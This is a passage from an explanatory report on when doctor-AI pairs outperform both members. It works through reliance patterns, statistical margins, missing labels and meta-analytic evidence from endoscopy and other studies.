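Many protocols never ask for the doctor's own answer. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, call a protocol "traditional" if the AI's advice appears alongside the case, so that the doctor never forms an answer without it. In a human-first protocol, she gives her answer before the advice appears. Under "displacement", she never sees the AI's answer. If the AI disagrees with her, a second doctor reads the case and the majority decides, so the log needs both doctors' answers. Displacement gave the highest accuracy in three of the paper's four medical settings, and the traditional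 protocol in the fourth. Since the protocol affects accuracy, the clinic shouldn't pool results from different protocols. If it prefers a traditional protocol, its doctors can still grade a random sample of videos without the AI.

Unaided answers can also come from a separate session. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, the colorectal study that Campagner and colleagues later analysed. The endoscopists diagnosed all the clips without the AI's diagnosis, then diagnosed the same clips with it at least two weeks later. The gap made them less likely to cling to their unaided answers, but everyone did the unaided session first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

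The AI's answer can be ambiguous too. The tool in this study updated its diagnosis from frame to frame, so Reverberi and colleagues logged both the diagnosis an algorithm extracted from the output and the one each endoscopist believed the AI had given. Campagner and colleagues' published counts seem to use the endoscopists' beliefs. Each clip was seen by 21 people, so with one fixed AI diagnosis per clip, the number of correct AI answers would be close to a multiple of 21, but it isn't. The AI's published accuracy may therefore reflect some misreadings of its output.

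The record also needs the date of each unaided answer, because people's unaided skill may decline after they start using AI. The review *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* (2026) cites evidence from several centres on how often endoscopists find adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies without AI, their detection rate was 28.4% before routine AI use and 22.4% after a period of it. A loss of skill, like carelessness in the unaided answers, can raise the gain even if the joint answers don't improve.

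Ferrario and colleagues offer a checklist of 14 items for anyone who wants others to accept a pair's answers. It covers:

- the intended use, the cases outside it and the protocol
- who may use the system and how they are trained
- why the labels and inputs suit the decision
- the three losses, the gain and its stability over time, including results for subgroups
- the cost of the interaction
- what happens when an answer is uncertain
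- updates, monitoring, incident reports and responsibility
- the choice of a fairness criterion, and audits against it

They consider a claim without these basics underspecified. But the checklist does not include the number of cases behind each figure, a confidence interval, or the share of cases where nobody established the correct answer. The clinic should add all three, because without them a gain of 0.1 on ten cases looks the same as a gain of 0.1 on ten thousand.

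### Eight patterns and two kinds of correction

If every answer is either right or wrong, each logged case follows one of eight patterns, which Campagner and colleagues call reliance patterns. They write each pattern as three digits, for the human's answer, the AI's answer and the joint answer, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In pattern 101, the doctor was right, the AI was wrong and the joint answer was right. The table gives the counts for the ten invented colitis cases and for two of the real studies.

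| Pattern | Human | AI | Joint answer | Ten invented cases | Colorectal lesions | Small bowel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | right | right | right | 4 | 6,464 | 3,076 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | 0 | 173 | 10 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 3 | 954 | 336 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 0 | 540 | 61 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 1 | 827 | 184 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 1 | 251 | 350 |
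| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | 0 | 245 | 3 |
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 1 | 1,126 | 460 |

In patterns 101 and 010, the joint answer matches the human's answer and not the AI's. Human correction holds if the human is right in most of these cases, which means 101 is more common than 010. In patterns 011 and 100, the joint answer matches the AI's answer and not the human's, and AI correction holds if 011 is more common than 100.

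Campagner and colleagues prove a theorem about pairs that never depart from an answer on which both members agree. In a yes-or-no task, such a pair achieves complementarity exactly when human correction and AI correction both hold. The proof takes a few lines. Write n(101) for the number of cases with pattern 101, and so on. Then:

right joint answers − right human answers = n(011) − n(100) + n(001) − n(110)

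right joint answers − right AI answers = n(101) − n(010) + n(001) − n(110)

The other patterns cancel out, because in them the joint answer and the member's answer are both right or both wrong. If the pair always keeps an answer that the human and the AI agree on, n(001) and n(110) are zero. The pair then beats the human exactly when n(011) is larger than n(100) (AI correction), and beats the AI exactly when n(101) is larger than n(010) (human correction). Complementarity requires the pair to beat both, so it requires both corrections.

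In the ten invented cases, human correction holds by 3 to 1 and AI correction by 1 to 0, so the pair makes two fewer errors than the AI and one fewer than the doctor. The theorem also works when some errors are more serious than others. If the clinic considers a missed case of active disease as bad as five false alarms, it gives each active case a weight of five before comparing the patterns.

If the AI is more accurate than the doctor, the clinic only has to check human correction, because a pair that beats the AI must also beat the doctor. If the doctor is more accurate, the clinic only has to check AI correction.

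The two equations hold even for pairs that sometimes depart from an agreed answer. Campagner and colleagues state this general version as a separate theorem. The clinic would also need these equations for a task with more than two possible answers. If the doctor grades a video 1, the AI grades it 3 and they settle on the correct grade of 2, the case has pattern 001 even though they gave different wrong answers at first.

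Ferrario proves that a process that only chooses among its members' answers cannot achieve complementarity. This is consistent with the theorem because Ferrario's proof uses the stricter, case-by-case benchmark.

### Two endoscopy records

The colorectal counts cover 10,580 readings. The endoscopists alone were right in 8,131 (76.9%), the AI alone in 7,715 (72.9%) and the pair in 8,490 (80.2%). When the final answer matched the endoscopist's and not the AI's, it was right 954 times and wrong 251 times, so human correction holds by a wide margin. When it matched the AI's and not the endoscopist's, it was right 827 times and wrong 540 times, so AI correction also holds.

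These endoscopists sometimes departed from an agreed answer, so the gain has to be calculated from the full equation: 827 − 540 + 245 − 173 = 359 more correct readings than the endoscopists achieved alone, or 3.4 percentage points. About a fifth of this gain (245 − 173 = 72) comes from readings in which the final answer differed from an agreed one. The gap of at least two weeks is a likely reason for these departures, since people who look at a clip afresh may change their minds whatever the AI's answer. Endoscopists could also answer "uncertain", and if the counts treat that as an error, some of the 245 readings are cases in which someone was first unsure and later decided correctly.

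The small-bowel counts cover 4,480 readings of 30 cases. The medical professionals alone were right in 77.7% of readings, the AI in 80.8% and the pair in 80.3%. AI correction holds, because the professionals switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one in 184 readings and from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 61. Human correction narrowly fails, because they kept a right answer against the AI's wrong one in 336 readings and a wrong answer against the AI's right one in 350. When the professional and the AI had agreed, the pair changed a wrong answer to a right one in 3 readings and a right answer to a wrong one in 10. The pair therefore had 21 fewer correct readings than the AI (336 − 350 + 3 − 10 = −21), or about half a percentage point.

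The difference between the two studies is partly due to their cases. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls a case an "opportunity" when the human is right and the AI wrong, and a "risk" when the AI is right and the human wrong. The colorectal study had 1,494 opportunity readings and 1,078 risk readings. The small-bowel study had 397 and 534, so a reader who overrode the AI at random there would have introduced more errors than they corrected.

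The two studies also differed in their AI, since the colorectal study used a real tool and the small-bowel study used a simulated one. The designer of a simulation decides how often its advice is wrong, and the simulated errors may not fall on the images that would mislead a real system. The clinic's doctors could do better or worse on capsule images than these readers did, depending on whether a real system's errors are easier or harder to spot.

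### The dominance trap

In all four studies without a gain, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and human correction failed. In the three with a gain, the clinicians were more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong AI can prevent a gain because people rely on it too much and stop correcting its errors. This explanation can be checked against their counts. In the table, differences are in percentage points, and the two middle columns show how often the final answer was the clinician's when the clinician and the AI disagreed.

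| Study | AI used | AI minus human | Stayed with a right human | Stayed with a wrong human | Pair minus better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tracings (ECG) | simulated | +10.7 | 86% | 59% | −3.6 |
| Colonoscopy, bleeding | simulated | +10.5 | 85% | 63% | −5.6 |
| Knee MRI | simulated | +3.9 | 91% | 84% | −3.0 |
| Small bowel | simulated | +3.1 | 85% | 66% | −0.5 |
| Spinal X-ray | real | −1.0 | 90% | 19% | +9.4 |
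| Colitis | simulated | −2.7 | 78% | 66% | +1.6 |
| Colorectal lesions | real | −3.9 | 64% | 23% | +3.4 |

In the four studies without a gain, clinicians lost accuracy mainly because they rejected correct advice, in 59% to 84% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. They do not seem to have relied too much on the AI. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer at least 85% of the time, more often than clinicians in the colitis and colorectal studies, which did have a gain.

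A simpler explanation is that the more accurate the AI is relative to the human, the more often it is right when they disagree, so the same willingness to override it does more damage. The colitis and small-bowel studies illustrate this, because their readers rejected correct advice about equally often. If the small-bowel readers had kept right and wrong answers at the colitis rates, human correction would still have failed, by about 309 to 355. If the colitis readers had behaved like the small-bowel readers, it would still have succeeded, by about 537 to 340. A clinic moving from colitis to capsule images could therefore lose its gain even if its doctors used the AI in exactly the same way.

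Seven studies are also too few to establish a general pattern. If the three gains had fallen among the seven studies at random, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance of their matching the three studies in which the clinicians were better than the AI. But three of the studies come from a single evaluation, and the AI was simulated in all four failures. Both studies with a real AI had a gain, so whether the AI is real or simulated could matter as much as its accuracy.

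People and an AI can do better together than either does alone even when the AI is more accurate than the people, though the gain is harder to achieve. In *Cooperation between artificial intelligence and endoscopists for diagnosing invasion depth*, a study of early stomach cancer, the AI was right on 72.5% of test images, the endoscopists on 70.0%, and a method that combined the two on 78.0%. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, the language model outscored people who worked without it, but people who saw its advice and made the final decision did better still.

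The colitis result is also a reason not to judge a process by how appropriately people seem to rely on the AI. By one common criterion, people should accept correct advice more often than they reject it. The colitis readers failed this criterion. When correct advice contradicted them, they accepted it 174 times and rejected it 345 times. They still achieved a gain because they were right most of the time when they overrode the AI.

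### How far chance could explain the figures

A short record without errors is only weak evidence that the error rate is low. If the long-run error rate is p, the chance of no error in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so 3/n serves as an approximate 95% upper bound on the error rate. After 30 cases without an error, the true rate could still be about 10%, and lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 such cases.

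The margin of error for a gain depends on how many cases the pair gets right and the member it is compared with gets wrong, and how many go the other way. If these counts are b and c, the difference is b − c and its standard error is about √(b + c). In the small-bowel study, the pair was right and the AI wrong in 339 readings, and the reverse was true in 360. The difference is −21, with a 95% interval from about −73 to +31, so even if every reading were independent, the study would not show whether the pair is better or worse than the AI in the long run.

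The clinic can use the same formula to decide how many cases to collect. Suppose it expects the pair to be right and the better member wrong in 6% of cases, and the reverse in 4%, for a gain of two percentage points. It would need about 960 cases to distinguish an observed gain of that size from zero. To have an 80% chance of observing a gain distinguishable from zero, it would need about twice as many.

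These calculations assume that the readings are independent, but readings are correlated when many people read the same images or a few people each read many images. On average, about 149 people read each small-bowel case. A standard correction divides the number of readings by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of readings per case and ρ is the correlation between two readings of the same case. If we assume a correlation of 0.1, the 4,480 readings give as much information about accuracy as roughly 280 independent ones, and the margin of error for an accuracy of 80% grows from about 1 percentage point to nearly 5.

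There may be even less evidence on how well readers catch the AI's errors. The AI was right in 81% of readings. If all the readers of a case saw the same simulated advice, the AI was wrong on only about six of the 30 cases, and all the study's evidence on catching errors would come from those six.

The spinal X-ray study has the largest gain of the seven studies, but it used only 12 images. Its published counts contain 288 readings, although seven orthopaedists reading each image once would produce 84. Nobody can calculate a proper margin of error from the counts without knowing how often each orthopaedist read each image, so the clinic's log should identify both the doctor and the case.

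Reverberi and colleagues handled the problem better in the colorectal study by using a statistical model that allows for differences between endoscopists and between lesions. They estimated that the AI's help multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.39 (95% interval 1.28 to 1.51). The improvement over the endoscopists alone is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though it could still be due to practice.

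It can also be unclear which member is better. In the X-ray study, the orthopaedists were right in 227 readings and the AI in 224, so four changed answers could have reversed the order. Picking the better member from the sample also tends to understate the pair's gain. Suppose the doctors and the AI each err in 20% of cases in the long run, independently. In samples of 100 cases, the lower of the two error rates will average about 18%. A pair with a true error rate of 18% would then show no gain on average, although its true gain is two percentage points. The clinic can avoid choosing by comparing the pair with each member separately and claiming a gain only if the pair clearly beats both.

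### An average gain and a gain for each person

Human-AI pairs can score higher on average than either the humans or the AI alone, even if no pair beats its better member. Suppose an AI scores 80, half the doctors score 70 alone, and the other half score 90. If the weaker doctors copy the AI and the stronger ones ignore it, they score 80 and 90. Their average is then 85, compared with 80 for the doctors alone and 80 for the AI alone, although each doctor has only matched the better of her own score and the AI's.

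*AI Agents for Inventory Control* tests for this in a stock-ordering game. Its 69 participants ordered stock for up to three products, each under a different arrangement with the computer. No one ordered the same product both with and without the language model's advice, so we can't directly observe how much any individual gained. The experiment can still put a lower limit on the share of people who gained.

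The reasoning works for any score t. If 80% of people would score t or less by taking the better of their own result and the AI's, but only 20% score t or less when they work with the AI, then at least 60% score above t only when they work with the AI, and each of them has gained. The lower limit on the share of people who gain is the largest such difference over all values of t.

| Product | Least share of people who gained | 95% interval | Average individual gain | 95% interval |
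|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.5% | 36.0% to 80.5% | 0.048 | 0.004 to 0.091 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 12.0% to 58.0% | −0.012 | −0.037 to 0.009 |
| 3 | 35.9% | 15.6% to 66.0% | 0.022 | −0.034 to 0.074 |

This is evidence that some people really gained, but not that most did. The estimated share exceeds half for only one product, and its interval includes values below half. For the second product, an estimated 30% or more of people gained, but the average individual gain was slightly negative, so others probably did worse with the AI.

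Chance may also have raised the estimates, because the method takes the largest difference between two samples. With 187 results across three products and three arrangements, each group had about 21 people. Two groups of 21 drawn from the same continuous distribution would show a largest difference of about 17 percentage points on average. The estimate for the first product is well above that, but the other two are less convincing.

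Unlike this experiment, the clinic has doctors log their own answer on the same videos they then grade with the AI, so it can calculate each doctor's gain directly if each has graded enough videos. The individual gains matter for the move to capsule images because an average gain that came from a few doctors may disappear if other doctors do the new work.

### What goes missing from a record

All these calculations assume that the log contains every case, with the right label. Often the right label is known only for the cases on which someone acted. Suppose a clinic examines 1,000 polyps, of which 400 are adenomas. The doctors and AI flag 360 of the adenomas and 60 harmless polyps, and only flagged polyps go to the laboratory. The record then contains 360 correct answers and 60 false alarms, an accuracy of 86%. Accuracy across all 1,000 polyps is 90%, but the record omits the 40 adenomas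 that the doctors and AI missed.

The gap also distorts the comparison of patterns, because the record contains disagreements that ended with a flag but none that ended with reassurance. So the clinic could see whether its doctors were right to flag a polyp the AI had dismissed, but not whether they were right to dismiss one the AI had flagged.

AI tools may widen this gap. Djinbachian, Haumesser and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Endoscopist Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps Assisted by Artificial Intelligence*, explain that developers designed AI systems for diagnosing polyps partly to make laboratory examination of very small ones unnecessary. Doctors would either remove the polyp and discard it, or diagnose it as harmless and leave it in place. Both strategies save work, but they also end the supply of independent laboratory results that would show whether the process still works.

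Checking a random sample can recover some of the missing outcomes. If the clinic in the example also checked a tenth of its 580 unflagged polyps, it would expect to find about 4 adenomas among 58. Multiplying by ten gives the correct estimate of 40 missed adenomas, though with so few polyps checked, the 95% interval runs from roughly 10 to 100. The clinic would have to choose the sample at random, since doctors would probably pick the doubtful polyps.

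Labels can also be wrong in the AI's favour if the person who sets them has seen its answer. This is a milder form of the circular record, in which the joint answer is treated as the truth. Suppose a doctor and an AI each err in 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, independently. A senior colleague labels the cases correctly, except that she adopts the AI's wrong answer in 50 of them. The AI's apparent error rate falls from 20% to 15%. The doctor's rises from 20% to 23%, because the colleague marks 40 of the doctor's right answers as wrong and 10 of the doctor's wrong answers as right.

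If a doctor rightly overrode the AI but the label is wrongly set in the AI's favour, the case counts as 010 instead of 101, so human correction loses a success and gains a failure. In the small-bowel study, where human correction failed by 336 to 350, eight such errors would be enough to account for the failure. This does not suggest that the labels were wrong, but they must be very accurate when the result is this close. In the colorectal study, Reverberi and colleagues established the correct answers by laboratory examination of the tissue, a different source of evidence from the video that the endoscopists and the AI judged.

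Some cases have no answer to label because the AI failed to produce one. If it answers 90 of 100 cases and gets 81 right, its accuracy is 90% on the cases it answered but 81% on all cases. In the colorectal study, the tool could display "no prediction", and endoscopists could report that its output was uncertain or that they had not noticed it. Reverberi and colleagues calculated the AI's accuracy twice, once excluding these readings and once counting them as errors. The clinic should do the same, and also log crashes and unreadable videos, since its doctors will have to deal with them on the new task too.

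Doctors may also give up on the AI partway through a case, perhaps because it is slow or the image looks strange. Suppose they abandon it in 100 hard cases out of 1,000 and log only the other 900. The doctor and AI together get 95% of those 900 right. If the doctors get 60% of the abandoned cases right by other means, accuracy over all 1,000 is 91.5%. The omission could matter far more on capsule images, because doctors who are new to them may abandon the AI more often. The clinic can avoid leaving these cases out by opening a log entry when the doctor opens the video, before anyone knows whether she will finish the case with the AI.

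## Features of a task and setting that make joint gains likely to recur

A complete colitis record can show the clinic that its doctors and AI corrected each other's errors. Before expecting the same on capsule images, the clinic needs to know what made those corrections possible and whether the same conditions will hold. Joint gains are more likely if the doctor and the AI err on different cases, if someone can tell which of them is right, if neither is much stronger than the other, and if the doctors can learn when to trust the AI. The evidence is stronger for some of these features than for others, and some can't be assessed until the doctors and AI have tried the new task.

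### Different errors

If a doctor and an AI always made the same errors, neither could correct the other. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on noisy evidence, shows how much a partial overlap in their errors reduces the gain from combining their judgments.

Suppose half of the capsule images show a lesion. The theory represents the doctor's overall impression of each image as a number, which is higher the more the image looks like a lesion. The numbers average +m for images with a lesion and −m for images without one. Individual images vary around these averages because some lesions are faint and some healthy folds look suspicious. The theory treats this variation as noise with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and a standard deviation of 1. The doctor answers "lesion" if the number is above zero, so she is right unless the noise moves the number to the other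 side of zero. Her accuracy is Φ(m), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below m. For an accuracy of 80%, m is about 0.84.

The AI has its own number for each image, with the same m and its own noise. When the two numbers are equally informative, the ideal way to combine them is to take their average. The average for images with a lesion is still m, but some of the noise cancels out. If r is the correlation between the doctor's noise and the AI's, the noise that remains has a standard deviation of √((1 + r)/2), and so:

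joint accuracy = Φ(m × √(2/(1 + r)))

| Correlation of the noise | Both wrong | Disagree | Disagreements settled correctly | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 76% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 23% | 65% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 10% | 56% | 81% |

When the doctor's and the AI's noise overlaps, they disagree less often and so have fewer chances to correct each other. The disagreements that remain are also harder to settle, because they tend to occur on images where both numbers are close to zero.

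The formula uses the correlation between the noise in the two impressions. The correlation between the errors, with each answer scored as right or wrong, is lower. It is about 0.29 when the noise correlation is 0.5, and about 0.69 when the noise correlation is 0.9. A clinic that put the error correlation from its log into the formula would therefore overestimate the gain.

The formula also gives an upper limit that few real pairs will reach, since it assumes that each member shares its full impression. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, studied aids that give only a yes-or-no answer. By their approximation, two independent members who are each 80% accurate can reach at most about 86% together, compared with 88% if the AI also shows how strong its evidence is.

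The clinic should not use the simpler formula for the largest possible gain in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), because it overstates the gain for these two members. It gives 17.7 percentage points, compared with 8.3 from the standard model. A gain of 17.7 points would mean a joint accuracy of 97.7%, but both members are wrong in 4% of cases, so even someone who always picked whichever member was right would reach only 96%.

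A pair may not gain even when the clinician and the AI make different errors. The correlation between the clinicians' errors and the AI's can be calculated from the counts that Campagner and colleagues published for seven clinical studies. It was about 0.01 in the spinal X-ray study, which had the largest gain. It was only 0.04 in the knee MRI study, but the pair did three points worse than the AI alone. The colorectal and small-bowel studies had almost the same correlation, 0.36 and 0.37, but only the colorectal study had a gain. Errors on different cases give a pair the opportunity to gain, but the radiologists reading the knee scans mostly failed to use it.

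The correlation for colitis was 0.13, much lower than for the small bowel. The clinic can't assume its own figures would follow this pattern, because the AI in both studies was simulated. It can measure the overlap for a real system only on capsule images with known answers.

The clinic can still look for reasons to expect the human and the AI to make different errors. Ferrario summarises a taxonomy by Rastogi and colleagues, who trace complementarity to differences between human and AI in information, objectives, models of the world and possible outputs. An AI trained on gastroenterologists' labels may have learned some of their mistakes, so the clinic should ask the AI's supplier where the labels came from.

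The disagreement rate provides another check, which doesn't require knowing the true answers. In a yes-or-no task, exactly one member is right in each disagreement, and the more accurate member is right in at least half of them. So if the pair always keeps an answer that both members gave, its gain over the more accurate member can't exceed half the disagreement rate. If the doctors and the AI disagree on 6% of a representative batch of capsule images, the gain on such images can be at most about three percentage points.

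### Someone who can tell which member is right

If two members are each right 80% of the time and share only a yes or a no, their joint accuracy stays at 80%. When they disagree, neither answer is more likely to be right, so they can do no better than choose at random. The rise to 88% in the ideal calculation comes entirely from knowing how strong each member's evidence was on each case.

A doctor can supply some of that knowledge if she is more confident when she is right than when she is wrong. Psychologists call this metacognitive sensitivity. One measure of it, the area under the "Type 2" curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that her confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

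Metacognitive sensitivity differs from calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A doctor who is right in 80% of cases and always says she is "80% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence does not help anyone decide when to overrule her. Campagner and colleagues expect metacognitive sensitivity to make it easier for people to correct an AI's errors, though they add that the protocol matters too.

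If doctors' confidence matches their accuracy on colitis videos, that is only weak evidence that it will on capsule images. A doctor may know from long experience which colitis videos are difficult without knowing which small-bowel images are. The clinic can check by asking doctors to grade some capsule images unaided and record how sure they are.

Even well-calibrated confidence does not guarantee a gain. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows this for yes-or-no tasks in which every member gives a calibrated probability and a fixed rule turns those probabilities into a joint answer. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same member, it does worse than the least accurate member in some situation. An invented set of 450 cases shows how this can happen.

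| Cases | Doctor's confidence | AI's confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 80% | both right in 180; in the other 20 they disagree and the AI is right |
| 200 | 80% | 90% | both right in 180; in the other 20 they disagree and the doctor is right |
| 50 | 80% | 80% | both give the same wrong answer |

The doctor is right in 180 of the 200 cases where she is 90% sure, and in 200 of the 250 where she is 80% sure, so she is calibrated. The AI is calibrated too, and each of them is right in 380 of the 450 cases, or 84%. If the pair followed whoever was more confident, they would be right in only 360 cases, or 80%, even though that rule seems sensible. If they followed the less confident member whenever they disagreed, they would be right in 400, or 89%.

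The example is contrived, but the clinic could not detect the problem from the doctors' performance alone or the AI's alone. A doctor who is right in 90% of the cases where she feels 90% sure may not be right that often when the AI disagrees with her. Even calibrated confidence on every case is not enough to secure a gain, so overall accuracy figures for the doctors and the AI are not enough either.

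The theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee in every possible situation, so it does not imply that gains are rare. Peng and colleagues describe two ways to avoid its limit. One is for the members to be independent, which nobody can ensure with a person and an AI. The other is to learn from data how the members' answers jointly relate to the truth, and a full track record provides that data. For colitis, the clinic can use its log to learn whether the person or the AI tends to be right in each kind of disagreement. That knowledge helps with capsule images only if the same relationship holds for them.

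The theorem also has one exception, since it is always safe to follow a member that is completely certain and calibrated. A clinic could therefore let one member decide and the other step in only for obvious errors.

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi find limits of a different sort. They divide the cases into kinds, such as sharp and blurred images, and assume that the pair's average loss on each kind lies somewhere between the losses of its members. On that assumption, no gain is possible in any of these situations:

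- each member's loss is the same on every kind of case
- one member is at least as good as the other on every kind
- the pair gives the human's answer the same weight on every kind

A gain requires the pair to lean on each member where that member is relatively good. In their example, the human's loss is 1.15 on one kind of case and 0.35 on the other, while the AI's is 0.2 and 0.8. The two kinds are equally common, and the pair gives the human a weight of 0.25 on the first kind and 0.75 on the second. Since the AI is better on average, the gain is the average of the human's weight times the amount by which the AI's loss exceeds the human's:

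gain = ½ × [0.25 × (0.2 − 1.15) + 0.75 × (0.8 − 0.35)] = 0.05

A joint gain can occur even when the human and the AI find the same kind of case harder. Donahue and colleagues get the same gain of 0.05 when both do worse on the first kind of case. The human's losses are 1.48 on the first kind and 0.02 on the second, and the AI's are 0.53 and 0.47. So even if blurred capsule images are hard for everyone, a gain is still possible.

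Donahue and colleagues assume that a pair cannot beat both of its members on a single kind of case. A doctor and an AI can do so when they pool their evidence, which is why the signal detection calculation gave a gain of eight points with only one kind of case and equal weights throughout. The limits fit a pair that mostly chooses between two finished answers, as many clinical pairs do.

Despite its gain, the pair does worse than the human alone on the second kind of case, with a loss of 0.46 compared with 0.35. Donahue and colleagues prove that, on their assumptions, any pair with a gain does no better than the human alone on at least one kind of case.

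Private information, which only one member has, makes both routes to a gain more likely when it is relevant to the task. A doctor who has talked to the patient may know about recent use of painkillers that can cause small-bowel ulcers, while the AI has only the images. Her errors are then less likely to coincide with the AI's, and she may know when the fact the AI lacks matters. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* lists points to settle before people and AI systems work together, including which member has information the other lacks and when each should judge independently. The clinic can list both members' inputs before it starts. If its doctors have the patient's history when they read colitis videos but won't have it when they read capsule images, one likely source of the earlier gain will be gone.

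### The type of task and the stronger member

The broadest evidence on when human-AI pairs achieve joint gains comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a preregistered meta-analysis of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers initially considered, 74 met the criteria, and these provided 370 separate results.

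Because the experiments used different scales, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. A positive g means the human-AI pair did better.

| Pair compared with | Experiments included | g | 95% interval |
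|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | all | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better member | all | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better member | decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Better member | creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Better member | people stronger than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Better member | AI stronger than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People choose from a fixed set of options in a decision task and produce something open-ended, such as a text or a picture, in a creation task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that human-AI combinations do better on creation tasks because these often mix parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. The interval for creation tasks includes zero and rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two types was statistically significant. A task's type is easy to see in advance. Grading colitis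 and spotting lesions are both decision tasks, so task type doesn't make the clinic's gains more or less likely to carry over from one to the other.

Whether the human or the AI was better alone made the largest difference to joint gains. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on several tasks. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

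Part of the pattern may have a simpler cause. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and people usually do better with help than without it. Any such improvement is a joint gain when the person was already better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the improvement has to be large enough for the person to overtake it.

Signal detection theory adds that there is little to win once one member is well ahead. If the members have different values of m, the ideal joint accuracy is:

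Φ(√((m_H² + m_AI² − 2r × m_H × m_AI)/(1 − r²)))

For a doctor at 80%, an AI at 90% and a noise correlation of 0.5, this gives 90.4%, so the best possible gain over the AI alone is 0.4 percentage points. One extra mistaken override in every 200 cases would cancel that gain. Meyer and Kuchar also find that the benefit is largest when the person and the aid are about equally sensitive. When their sensitivities differ widely, a small misjudgement about how much to trust the aid can make the pair perform worse than its better member. In several experiments they review, people gave the aid too little weight.

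Diagnosis with a large language model is a recent example of a wide gap. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 92%.

The clinic can learn which member is stronger on capsule images by testing each separately, which is easier than testing them together. The supplier's published accuracy gives a first indication, though the clinic's patients and cameras may differ from those in the supplier's tests.

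The averages in the table are poor forecasts for any single clinic. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in gains and losses reflects something other than sampling error, and the features they examined explain only part of it. They found no significant effect of showing explanations or the AI's confidence. Showing confidence could still help when it tracks correctness and people use it, because they compared experiments by whether the AI displayed its confidence, not by whether those conditions held.

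A later meta-analysis by the same team covers generative AI, which produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for papers, judge whether they qualified and extract the figures. The agents collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the comparisons measured the AI alone, so the evidence on joint gains comes from a small part of the total.

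The shortfall has therefore persisted through the change from mostly older systems to generative ones. In 2024, only four results came from people and AI doing separate parts of the task, too few to show a clear effect. In 2026, dividing the labour was associated with better results relative to the better member (p = 0.031). This is weak support, because *AutoAnalysis* tests many features without correcting for their number, and experiments that divide the labour may differ in other ways. Humans also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage. If the clinic did let the AI set aside clearly normal images and had doctors grade the rest, the colitis record would no longer directly apply to this new protocol.

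Reviews of health care find that it is uncommon for a clinician and an AI together to outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that pairs outperformed both of their members less often than expected. Pairs did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the task over to the other. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of the studies reported benefits, but they defined effectiveness inconsistently, so a reported benefit does not necessarily mean that the pair outperformed the AI alone.

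On this evidence, the clinic should not expect a gain on a new decision task, especially if the AI is stronger than its doctors, unless it has a specific reason to think its case is different.

### Feedback, checking and working conditions

One reason to expect a joint gain to recur would be that the doctors have learned when the AI is wrong. That requires feedback, meaning that they find out the right answer soon after giving their own. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 studies from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most gave people little chance to learn. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten of the 74 included conditions with feedback.

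| Conditions | Pair against better member (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
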